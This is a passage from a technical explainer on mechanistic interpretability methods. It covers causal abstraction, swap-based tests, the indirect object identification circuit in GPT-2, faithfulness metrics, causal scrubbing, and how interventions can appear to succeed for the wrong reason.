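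The researchers must choose the number of regions, and they tried 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000. The regions became narrower as their number grew, but Llama's stayed mostly thematic even at 32,000, while Gemma's tended to follow particular words. Broad concepts such as emotion often spread over several neighbouring regions, so a graph with one node per region would split "emotion" into more or fewer nodes depending on how many regions the researcher chose.

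### How the choice of unit could change the explanation

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the type of unit determines which findings are possible. The argument behind this claim has three steps:

1. The mediator fixes which interventions an experimenter can make.
2. Experimenters test a graph only against those interventions.
3. So a variable that the network spreads across the chosen units cannot appear in the graph.

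If this is right, two careful studies of the same behaviour could produce different graphs just because one used neurons as nodes and the other used subspaces.

The two neurons that hold (X + Y) + Z and (X + Y) − Z illustrate step 1. On the base input (2, 3, 4), the neurons hold 9 and 1, and on the source input (5, 2, 6), they hold 13 and 1. To change X + Y to 7 while leaving Z at 4, the experimenter needs 11 and 3. Swapping whole neurons can't produce these values, but swapping along the right direction can. The experimenter could also set the neurons to 11 and 3 directly, but would need to know the direction to work out those values. So the mediator limits interventions only when combined with a rule about where the new values come from. The mediator also determines what counts as changing one variable and nothing else.

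Step 2 is true of any single IIA score but not of research as a whole, because experimenters can check a graph of attention heads by swapping subspaces inside the heads or by reading a head's weights. The inputs also limit the test, since no unit, however fine, will separate two variables that always take the same value in the chosen sentences.

Step 3 is too strong. In the hierarchical equality network, the comparison B1 was spread over two neurons but still had a node in the graph, because the two neurons formed a group that held nothing else. The problem arises when two variables share the same units. Even then, a variable may still be partly detectable. In the network rotated by 20°, swapping a single neuron in place of x1 scored 94%. Learned units can have the opposite problem and supply a variable that the network doesn't use. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the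 choice of unit changes which graphs score well.

Graphs built from different units don't necessarily conflict, just as a gas's temperature doesn't conflict with the motions of its molecules. Two graphs are compatible when the coarser one follows from the finer one by ignoring variables, grouping them or merging their values, but they conflict if they predict different outputs for the same intervention. Researchers can't tell which case applies from the type of unit alone, so they have to compare the graphs in detail.

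### Juana, Kristi and the mango

The text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". Kristi is the subject of the second sentence and Juana is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). They usually measure the logit difference, the network's score for "Juana" minus its score for "Kristi" before it converts scores into probabilities.

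*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of attention heads. One version of the paper counts 28 heads and another 26, in seven classes. At the second "Kristi", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "Kristi", so they attend to "Juana" and copy it into the output. The circuit also includes backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the name movers. A later method, described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), recovered the same circuit by following whole paths from input to output.

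The circuit identifies the S-inhibition heads but not exactly what they transmit, which could be which name is repeated or where that name first appeared. Four prompts distinguish these two possibilities.

| Opening names | Giver in the second sentence | First position of the repeated name | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juana and Kristi | Kristi | second | Juana |
| Kristi and Juana | Kristi | first | Juana |
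| Kristi and Juana | Juana | second | Kristi |
| Juana and Kristi | Juana | first | Kristi |

With the top row as the base, copying the four heads' outputs from the second row changes only the position, copying from the third changes only the name, and copying from the fourth changes both. Wang and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and found that both signals contribute to the logit difference and that their effects roughly add. If, for illustration, the position signal is worth 2 points and the name signal 1, the base has a logit difference of 3. Reversing the position gives −2 + 1 = −1, reversing the name gives 2 − 1 = 1, and reversing both gives −3.

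This allows a sharper test of whether the accounts are compatible. If the head circuit is taken to show only that these heads carry information about the subject, the two-variable account adds detail without contradicting it. But if someone labels the heads "the name to avoid", the accounts disagree about an experiment that researchers can run. In the second row that name is still Kristi, so the label predicts no change from 3, whereas the two-variable account predicts −1.

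Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the two-variable account more closely in *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), a set of shared tests for comparing methods. They fitted a graph that predicts the logit difference from position and name, looked for each variable in the outputs of the four heads, and measured the mean squared error of the predictions. The best division into whole heads assigned position to three heads and name to the fourth, with errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for name. Using selected neurons instead of whole heads reduced these errors to 2.22 and 2.35, and using DAS reduced them to 2.20 and 2.08.

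So the two variables are partly visible even when the units are whole heads. Finer units help, especially for the name, but the graph remains approximate. With an error of about 2.1, predictions typically miss by nearly 1.5 logits, enough to change the odds between the two names more than fourfold.

Researchers who trained SAEs on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers gave another account of the same heads. They concluded that the model tracks whether a name stands before or after the word "and", rather than whether it comes first or second. The two descriptions coincide in all four prompts above and predict the same result for every swap, so DAS would give them identical scores on these prompts. A sentence without "and", such as "Juana met Kristi at the market", would distinguish them, because the position signal should weaken or vanish there if the network relies on "and". The question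 is what one variable means, and better inputs could settle it with heads or subspaces as the units, but nobody had thought to test the "and" hypothesis before the SAE work.

For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares SAEs with a dictionary of features computed from labelled names and positions. The labelled dictionary approximated the relevant activations well, and researchers could use it to change the network's answers as intended. SAEs trained on IOI sentences or on general web text also contained interpretable features for the task, but they gave less control. They failed to capture some relevant concepts when others had slightly larger magnitude, and they split some two-valued concepts into many features.

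### Comparing units on the same variables

Evidence from one task and one small model can't settle which units are best. MIB covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of school science questions, with an extra task on facts about cities. The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, and the benchmark includes only model-task pairs in which the model performs reasonably well. One part of MIB compares circuits, and the other fixes a graph and measures how well each type of unit captures the graph's variables.

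As in the PLOT experiment, the graph for multiple-choice questions has two variables, the correct option's position and its letter. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base, with the letter D, and second in the source, with the letter R. Swapping in the source's position should make the network answer B, the base's second letter, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer R. The table gives IIA in per cent for Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

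| Unit | ARC (easy), letter | ARC (easy), position | Colours, letter | Colours, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 95 (97) | 77 (93) |
| Selected neurons | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 84 (99) | 63 (84) |
| Selected SAE features | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 73 (90) | 51 (65) |
| Whole vector | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 61 (100) | 44 (77) |

DAS had the highest average in every column, as it did for Llama-3.1 8B. Its advantage was clearest for position. For the letter, copying the whole vector scored 100% at the best layer, and selected neurons also beat DAS there. We can learn little about the units from the whole vector's success, since at some point the vector at the final token mostly holds the finished answer. Position is harder because the experimenter has to move it without moving the letter.

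SAE features did worse than plain neurons in all four columns, and at the best layer for position they did worse than the whole vector. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues call SAEs "high-variance" because their scores sometimes approach the best method's and sometimes the worst's. DAS had an advantage over SAEs because it trained a new subspace for each variable on the same score that the benchmark reports, whereas the SAEs were trained beforehand and the researchers could only choose among their features. The result is therefore evidence about how well these particular SAEs capture known variables, and it leaves open how useful they are for finding unknown ones. The colour task has only about a hundred training examples, so small differences between its scores mean little. None of the units gave more than weak evidence for a carry-the-one variable in addition problems.

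The circuit part of MIB shows that connections can matter as much as components. One of its scores measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full network's preference for the correct answer, where 0 is best. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a fast method for estimating indirect effects scored 0.03 when it selected individual connections and 0.38 when it selected whole components. Random circuits scored 0.75. Selecting a component includes all its outgoing connections, even those the task doesn't use.

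*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later public competition, in which combining several methods improved some circuit scores. For causal variables, one team entered two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions during training. On the city facts in Llama-3.1, DAS had averaged 75% for a city's continent, 58% for its country and 63% for its language. The simpler extension scored 84%, 70% and 72%. The team didn't enter results for the variables in IOI or ARC, so the gains may not carry over to those tasks.

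The regions of Shafran and colleagues are a non-linear alternative learned without a graph. They beat selected neurons on five of eight benchmark tasks across the two models, did better than large SAEs and were often competitive with DAS. Because the regions were learned before anyone chose a variable to look for, it is harder to attribute their scores to units made to fit the graph. The extended versions of DAS lack this protection, and Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear function may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. They ask for further controls before anyone treats the higher scores as evidence of better explanations.

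## How faithfulness is measured

Researchers use scores like those in MIB to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches how the network actually computes. The word covers at least four claims, and an explanation can satisfy one of them and fail another:

- The parts that the explanation includes produce the right output on their own.
- When an experimenter changes a variable, the output changes as the graph predicts.
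- The parts that the explanation leaves out have no influence on the behaviour.
- The behaviour depends on every part that the explanation includes.

Consider a network that adds three digits. It has internal units A = X + Y, B = X + Y and D = X, and it outputs

O = max(A, B) + Z

A and B are duplicates, so the output is always correct, and D has no effect on it. Suppose a researcher finds A but overlooks B, and proposes that A holds P in the graph O = P + Z.

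On the input (2, 3, 4), A and B are both 5. Setting B to 0 leaves the maximum at 5 and the output at 9. It doesn't change the output on any other input either, so A and Z reproduce the network's output perfectly without B. The graph predicts the results of swaps less reliably. With (5, 2, 6) as the source, A becomes 7 and the output becomes 11, as the graph predicts. With (1, 1, 6) as the source, A becomes 2 and the graph predicts 6, but the output stays at 9 because B is still 5. Over all pairs of inputs, the network and graph agree after 53% of swaps. B does influence the output, since raising it to 7 changes the output to 11. The network also doesn't need A, because setting A to 0 leaves the output at 9.

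If the researcher assigns P to A and B together and always swaps both, every prediction is correct. Adding D to the explanation wouldn't make any of these predictions wrong, even though the behaviour doesn't depend on D.

### Complete and minimal circuits

IIA is the share of swaps after which the network and graph agree, so it measures whether variables respond to interventions as predicted. Circuit research usually starts by testing whether the chosen parts can produce the output alone. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with an average over similar sentences that contain three different names. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

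An overlooked duplicate can survive this test, as B did, so Wang and colleagues added two criteria. Write F for the performance, C for the circuit and M for the full model. The circuit is complete if, for every set K of its parts,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small

In the adder, let F be the output on (2, 3, 4), and let the circuit contain A but not B. Removing A reduces the circuit's output to 4, while the full network still outputs 9. The gap of 5 shows that the circuit is missing a part. A circuit is minimal if, for each part, there is some set of parts K such that removing the part changes F a lot once K is gone. In a circuit with A, B and D, A and B pass because removing either one matters once the other is gone, but D fails because removing it never matters.

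A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. But when they built a subset K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's entire score. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1%. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct answer's score. Its score came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the main circuit's did, but removing one class of heads showed that it was incomplete.

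Later tests separate the claims more strictly. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes that a circuit and the model should be equally likely to outperform each other, that the rest of the network should retain no information about the task, and that removing any connection should cause a significant loss. The paper tests six published circuits. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed the last test, called minimality, while two circuits approximated the model about as well after 20% of their connections were removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a score called "kill", which measures how much removing the circuit damages the intact model. If the experimenter replaced values with zeros in the adder, a circuit containing only A would have perfect faithfulness but a kill score of zero.

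Comparing a circuit with random ones is a weaker check. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. The circuits are clearly better than chance, but because all 75 passed, the test can't be used to choose among them.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange test changes a variable and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In causal scrubbing, the experimenter instead makes every replacement that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right, and checks that the behaviour stays the same.

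Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates the method with a small network that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D computes whether either condition holds. The third number and another part, C, are irrelevant. The test proceeds backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7).
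2. For each part that the hypothesis includes, draw another input that agrees with the reference on that part's variable. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
3. For each part that the hypothesis leaves out, such as C, use its value on any random input.
4. Repeat the process for whatever feeds into each included part. A should depend only on the first number, so the other two numbers it receives can come from elsewhere.
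5. Run the network with all these replacements and compare its average performance with normal.

One run can therefore combine many inputs. Redwood Research used up to 51 at once on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Redwood hypothesized that two heads check whether the sequence opens correctly and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while another head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Scores were scaled so that 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. The hypothesis scored 88% when it included details of how the two heads get their information, 84% when it included details for the other head instead, and 72% when it included both. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements and so has more chances to fail, which means a vague explanation can score higher than a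 detailed one that is closer to the truth.

In induction, a model that has seen "A B" predicts B after the next A. The simplest explanation of how a two-layer model does this scored 35%, and an explanation that let information flow along more paths scored 86%. One of the method's developers later wrote that a score of about 95% would have suggested the explanation was basically correct, but that he didn't know what the lower scores meant.

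An incorrect hypothesis can still score highly under causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't distinguish which one a part detects. Leaving out a part that normally suppresses the behaviour can also inflate the score, because scrambling that part may improve performance and hide other errors.

### Hypotheses that only some tests accept

Interchange tests and causal scrubbing both evaluate a hypothesis by the final output. Another standard, locally consistent abstraction, checks each step of the computation separately. It requires a function that translates the value of each network part into the value of the corresponding graph variable. At each step, translating before the computation must give the same result as translating after it.

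Each of these tests accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Suppose the adder averages its duplicates instead of taking the larger one:

O = (A + B)/2 + Z

The hypothesis is again that A alone holds P. In an ordinary run, A equals X + Y and O equals A + Z, so the hypothesis is locally consistent as long as the values at each step come from the same run. An interchange test rejects it, because copying a 7 into A on the input (2, 3, 4) gives an output of (7 + 5)/2 + 4 = 10, whereas the graph predicts 11. Causal scrubbing also rejects it. The hypothesis leaves out B, so replacing B's 5 with a 7 should leave the output at 9, but the output changes to 10.

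The correct graph assigns P to A and B together. We can add a variable Q = X × Y that influences nothing, and assign it to the idle unit D, which actually holds X. Swapping D doesn't change the output of the network or the graph, so this invented variable passes both the interchange test and causal scrubbing. It fails local consistency because D is 2 for both (2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 4), while Q is 6 for the first and 8 for the second, so no function of D can give Q.

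Causal scrubbing also accepts a hypothesis that the other two reject, a graph in which every variable, including the output, stores everything it receives. Two different inputs never agree on such a variable, so the experimenter can't replace anything, and performance is perfect. In other cases causal scrubbing is stricter, because it can feed different inputs into the same part of the model along different paths, which creates combinations that ordinary swaps never produce.

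How much these disagreements matter depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation that overlooks B predicts the adder's answers on ordinary inputs just as well, but someone who uses it to edit the network will get the wrong result.

### Replacement values, connections and averages

To disable a part, an experimenter has to replace its value with another, and the choice of replacement can change how faithful the same explanation of the same network appears. For the adder that takes the larger of A and B, the explanation with A alone got every output right when B was set to zero. If the experimenter instead sets B to 9, the average of X + Y over all pairs of digits, the output is right only when X + Y is at least 9, which is 55% of the time. If they use B's value from a random input, the output is right 53% of the time.

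Zero is an arbitrary value that a part may never take in practice. Redwood Research argues for using values from random inputs instead, because these keep the part's usual range of activity and remove only its connection to the current input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists another option, the constant that least harms the model's performance. The paper also repeats its main zero-replacement experiments with averages to check whether the findings hold.

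Which circuit is correct can depend on whether connections are tested by swapping in their values from another input or by setting them to zero. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because a compiler called Tracr had produced it from a short program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Swapping its value therefore changes nothing, which implies that the connection doesn't belong in the circuit, but setting it to zero destroys the position information, which implies that it does. Earlier researchers had included the connection in the "true" circuit and concluded that three automatic search methods, all based on swaps, had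 failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that is correct for swaps, a version of each method recovered it perfectly.

They also re-examined the IOI circuit and its score of 87%. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit by its connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. Replacing a head's output affects everything downstream, while replacing a connection affects only the component that receives it. Testing the connections, at the token positions the circuit specifies, gave a median score well above 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from individual prompts instead of averages, and when heads were disabled at every token position. Sentences that name the giver first, such as "Kristi and Juana found a mango. Kristi gave it to",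 scored higher than sentences that name the recipient first.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the full model, so the score is 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. A good average can therefore hide large errors in both directions. Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first gave much higher scores for the IOI circuit, and that a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

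### Causes that single ablations miss

When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Four of the eight backup heads in the circuit closely resembled name movers, while the rest behaved in various other ways before the ablation. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had led the model to compensate, but they didn't test this.

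*The Hydra Effect* (2023) gives a minimal model of such self-repair. The output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The backup f is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when an experimenter changes x. If u is 5, then y is 5 + 0 before the experimenter ablates x by setting it to 0, and 0 + 5 afterwards. Suppose instead that f always equals −x. Then y is 0 both before and after the ablation. Ablating x has no effect on the output in either case, although x normally supplies the whole output in the first case and is cancelled by f in the second.

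Philosophers call the backup case preemption. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) contrasts it with overdetermination, in which several sufficient causes act at once. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock and both rocks hit a bottle at the same time, either rock alone would have broken it. Units A and B in the adder are like the two rocks. An experimenter studying preemption can disable the main part and then look for whatever takes over, but in overdetermination, disabling parts one at a time reveals neither cause.

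Mueller recommends disabling parts in combination and injecting high values into inactive parts. Injection works on the adder, where setting A to 0 has no effect but setting it to 7 raises the output from 9 to 11. It is unclear how often these interventions are necessary in language models. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each can still be detected.

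Requiring every part to affect the final output can also hide earlier steps. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, an existing circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for "the next item" with nothing feeding into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output and found a chain leading from individual numbers to lists of numbers and then to increasing sequences.

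Compensation also occurs in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. Ablating a layer in these models therefore also changes the next layer's correction, and the experimenter sees only the net effect. This pattern can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit, because GPT-2 doesn't show it.

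### Testing the tests

To find out which metrics they can trust, researchers need systems whose correct explanation they already know. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes ten, including a gas, a predator–prey population, a computer processor and a transformer compiled with Tracr. The researchers paired each system with a correct high-level model and with deliberately broken alternatives, then tried more than thirty metrics. A good metric had to give a correct explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a broken one an error of at least 0.15.

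Metrics based on causal abstraction did best overall, but their results differed in six further experiments with subtle faults. IIA detected only two of the six faults. Because it compares only outputs, it can miss errors in intermediate variables. Méloux and colleagues' own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), averages the mismatch between system and graph over many interventions, including some on parts that the graph leaves out. According to the graph, interventions on those parts should have no effect, so if changing B has an effect, that counts against the explanation of the adder that includes only A. CAE detected all six faults, but it missed two without the interventions on left-out parts.

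For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell good explanations from bad ones, but rare errors take more. In transformers compiled to rank the items in a list, Méloux and colleagues tested a graph that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, which happens less often in longer lists. The number of interventions needed to detect the error 95% of the time therefore grew in proportion to the list's length, at roughly 2.5 per item.

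The same team designed both the benchmark and the winning metric, so an independent set of faults would be a harder test. CAE also needs an explicit translation from the system's states to the graph's variables. The researchers wrote this translation by hand here, but finding one for a trained language model is much of the problem.

Another source of error is the limited number of interventions behind a score. If a researcher decides in advance to run n tests, each scored between 0 and 1, a standard bound puts the true average within

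√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 0.019. The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses bounds that remain valid under repeated checking. The simplest version widens the margin to 0.046, while a version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to certify a result.

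Asiaee applied these bounds to a network that recognises handwritten digits and to simplified versions that keep 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped every remaining unit with probability p. The table shows how often the original and simplified networks agreed.

| How the layer was simplified | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.689 | 0.990 |
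| Merging units with learned functions | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Removing units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 |

All three could be certified as at least 90% faithful with p = 0.1, the best of them after 64 tests, but none could with p = 0.5. A claim that a simplified network is "99% faithful" therefore means little unless we know what kind of swap was used to test it.

For the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee copied the outputs of selected heads from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted one. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered 96% to 97% of the original behaviour. For the smallest circuit, which contained only name mover heads, 110 tests were enough to certify at least 90% recovery. But name movers act near the end of the computation, after the model has selected the name to copy, so restoring their outputs can recover the answer without showing how the model selected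 it. Asiaee points out that the bounds certify the value of a chosen score, not whether that score captures the network's causal structure.

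## Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

A swap can produce exactly the output that a graph predicts without touching the part of the network that normally does the work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three internal neurons that takes in a number x and outputs x again:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x and output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

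The third neuron carries the input x to the output. The first also holds x, but it is causally disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, which means that it is 0 for every input but would change the output if someone set it to another value.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the base state is (1, 0, 1) and the source state is (5, 0, 5).

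| What the experimenter copies | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the experimenter replaces only the base's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source's h₁ is larger by 4, so the replacement adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The change to h₁ has no effect, but the change to h₂ is doubled in the output, which rises by 4. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction scores an IIA of 100%, as h₃ does, for a graph with one variable that stores x.

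### Name position in GPT-2

Large language models have many disconnected directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix converts their values into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The hidden layer therefore has a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions that has no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in the indirect object identification task, which indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden neurons of that layer's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to play no significant part in the task. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the logit difference. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone on average.

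| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons of the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and copying the whole hidden layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so for the residual-stream direction the researchers instead removed the part that cannot directly affect where the three main name-mover heads attend. The direction kept most of its effect. It was also close to the direction that shifts those heads' attention most, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions. DAS can therefore find either a direction that the network uses or one that it doesn't.

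The researchers expect misleading directions in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found such a direction, and its effect was stronger. Random weights contain nothing the network learned about names, so this is strong evidence that a misleading direction can exist even when the MLP plays no role in the task.

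They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along one direction could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

### What counts as a real effect

Several of the researchers who developed DAS reject the word "illusion". In Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they apply the test of removing the disconnected part to h₃, the neuron that does the work. The output of the small network depends only on the state's component along (0, 2, 1), so the direction of h₃ splits into two parts:

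(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part is disconnected. Swapping along the second part alone raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so h₃ loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the result for h₃, the neuron the network actually uses. These calculations leave the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, brings the output back to 5 for both directions, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the result for h₃ even worse. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the neuron the network uses, because this network has a single output and the remaining part always points along (0, 2, 1). The MLP in GPT-2 outputs 768 numbers, so the test has more to distinguish there.

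Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a fall of about 50% in the logit difference can be trivial. For example, the correct name's probability could drop from 0.505 to 0.5025 without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if changing it removes almost half the preference, even if that doesn't reverse the answer. The objection to the work on facts is more serious because each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. It may therefore have learned only to return the source's answer, like the trivial model of addition. The name experiments avoid this problem because their test sentences used new names and templates.

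The two sides also define a real effect differently. For Makelov and colleagues, it must travel along a path the network uses in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues ask whether interventions on a part of the network reliably change the output as the causal graph predicts. If a mixed direction passed that test, they would regard it as evidence of hidden causal structure. In the small network, for example, one can split the hidden state into components along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃, which contribute x, −x and x to the output. On this description, the network copies its input twice and cancels one copy, and the "misleading" direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, carries one of the copies.

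Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small example. They argue that in a transformer, redescribing the misleading direction as the working one would mean mixing an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, although these do different jobs. They also concede that an MLP could contain two real signals that cancel, but doubt that this happens in every MLP between two communicating components. The result with random weights supports this doubt. However, Wu and colleagues are right that a large disconnected part doesn't prove that a direction is misleading.

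Another possible test is whether the swap produces a state that the network never reaches by itself. In the small network, every input gives a state of the form (x, 0, x). Swapping along the misleading direction produces (3, 2, 1), and copying h₃ produces (1, 0, 5). Both break the pattern, so the test doesn't distinguish them. Satchel Grant and colleagues (2025) drew a finer distinction, described in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). A departure from the network's normal states is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect behaviour, and pernicious if it activates normally inactive pathways.

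Copying h₃ is harmless in this sense, because the only unusual value is h₁, which doesn't affect the output. The misleading swap is pernicious, because h₂ goes from 0 to 2 and contributes 4 of the output's 5 units. But this classification treats each neuron as a separate pathway. Someone who looked only at outputs could call both departures harmless, because both patched states give the same output as the normal state (5, 0, 5).

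### Parasite features

A direction can mislead even when none of its parts is dormant. Consider a language model that uses the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", and its number to choose between "is" and "are". Gender should have no influence on the verb. Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron to this model that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs stay the same. A direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls verb number would still let an experimenter change "is" to "are" by swapping in a subject of the other gender.

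They call a variable found in this way a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, to a steering direction, which changes the output. A variable can be a parasite feature even if both directions are active in ordinary runs, provided the network doesn't use the first to control the second. "Use" is hard to define in a large network. Sutter and colleagues offer two signs that the directions are independent: the two concepts are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't alter how the other controls the output.

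They prove that an invertible linear map can make a parasite feature pass the swap test for every pair of inputs if three conditions hold:

1. One direction separates the two kinds of input by a clear margin.
2. Going far enough along another direction produces one output, and going far enough the opposite way produces the other.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and inputs of the same kind lie close enough together that a single amplification factor works for every pair. It must carry the state past the output threshold when the inputs differ in kind, but not when they are of the same kind.

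Suppose that along the first direction one kind of input lies between −1.1 and −0.9 and the other between 0.9 and 1.1. Along the second direction, all inputs lie within 0.2 of zero, and the output changes only beyond 1 or −1. The map takes the source's value minus the base's along the first direction and adds it to the base along the second. If the inputs differ in kind, this shifts the base by at least 1.8, which is enough to cross a threshold from anywhere within 0.2 of zero. If they are of the same kind, the shift is at most 0.2 and the output doesn't change. Multiplying the difference by any factor from about 0.7 to just under 4 before adding it would also work. These conditions can hold whether or not the network itself ever connects the two directions.

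The proof assumes that a swap between inputs of the same kind should not change the output. This assumption is consistent with the graph only if the network's outputs already match the graph's in runs without swaps.

Researchers who allow only linear maps do so partly because unrestricted non-linear maps can match any algorithm to any network, but the theorem shows that linear maps are risky too. Plain rotations are safer because they have to read and write along the same direction, so they can transfer at most half of the difference between two perpendicular directions. In the example, a rotation would transfer between 0.9 and 1.1, often too little to cross the threshold. Rotations still carry some risk, as Sutter and colleagues show in a second theorem, which requires the two kinds of input to lie further apart.

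### Gender and verbs, carrying and sums

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. The map rotates the activation vector and then applies a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates. The experimenter then swaps one of those two.

In the invented graph for the first experiment, a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model follows this rule. Yet in Pythia-1B, swapping in the subject's gender strongly shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs on sentences that the map had not been trained on. Plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect in this model. In GPT-2 Medium they worked slightly better than the more flexible map, multiplying the odds by about 13 at the best layer, compared with 12 for the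 map. Nobody would seriously propose this graph, but the results show that a successful swap may be weak evidence that a model follows the graph being tested.

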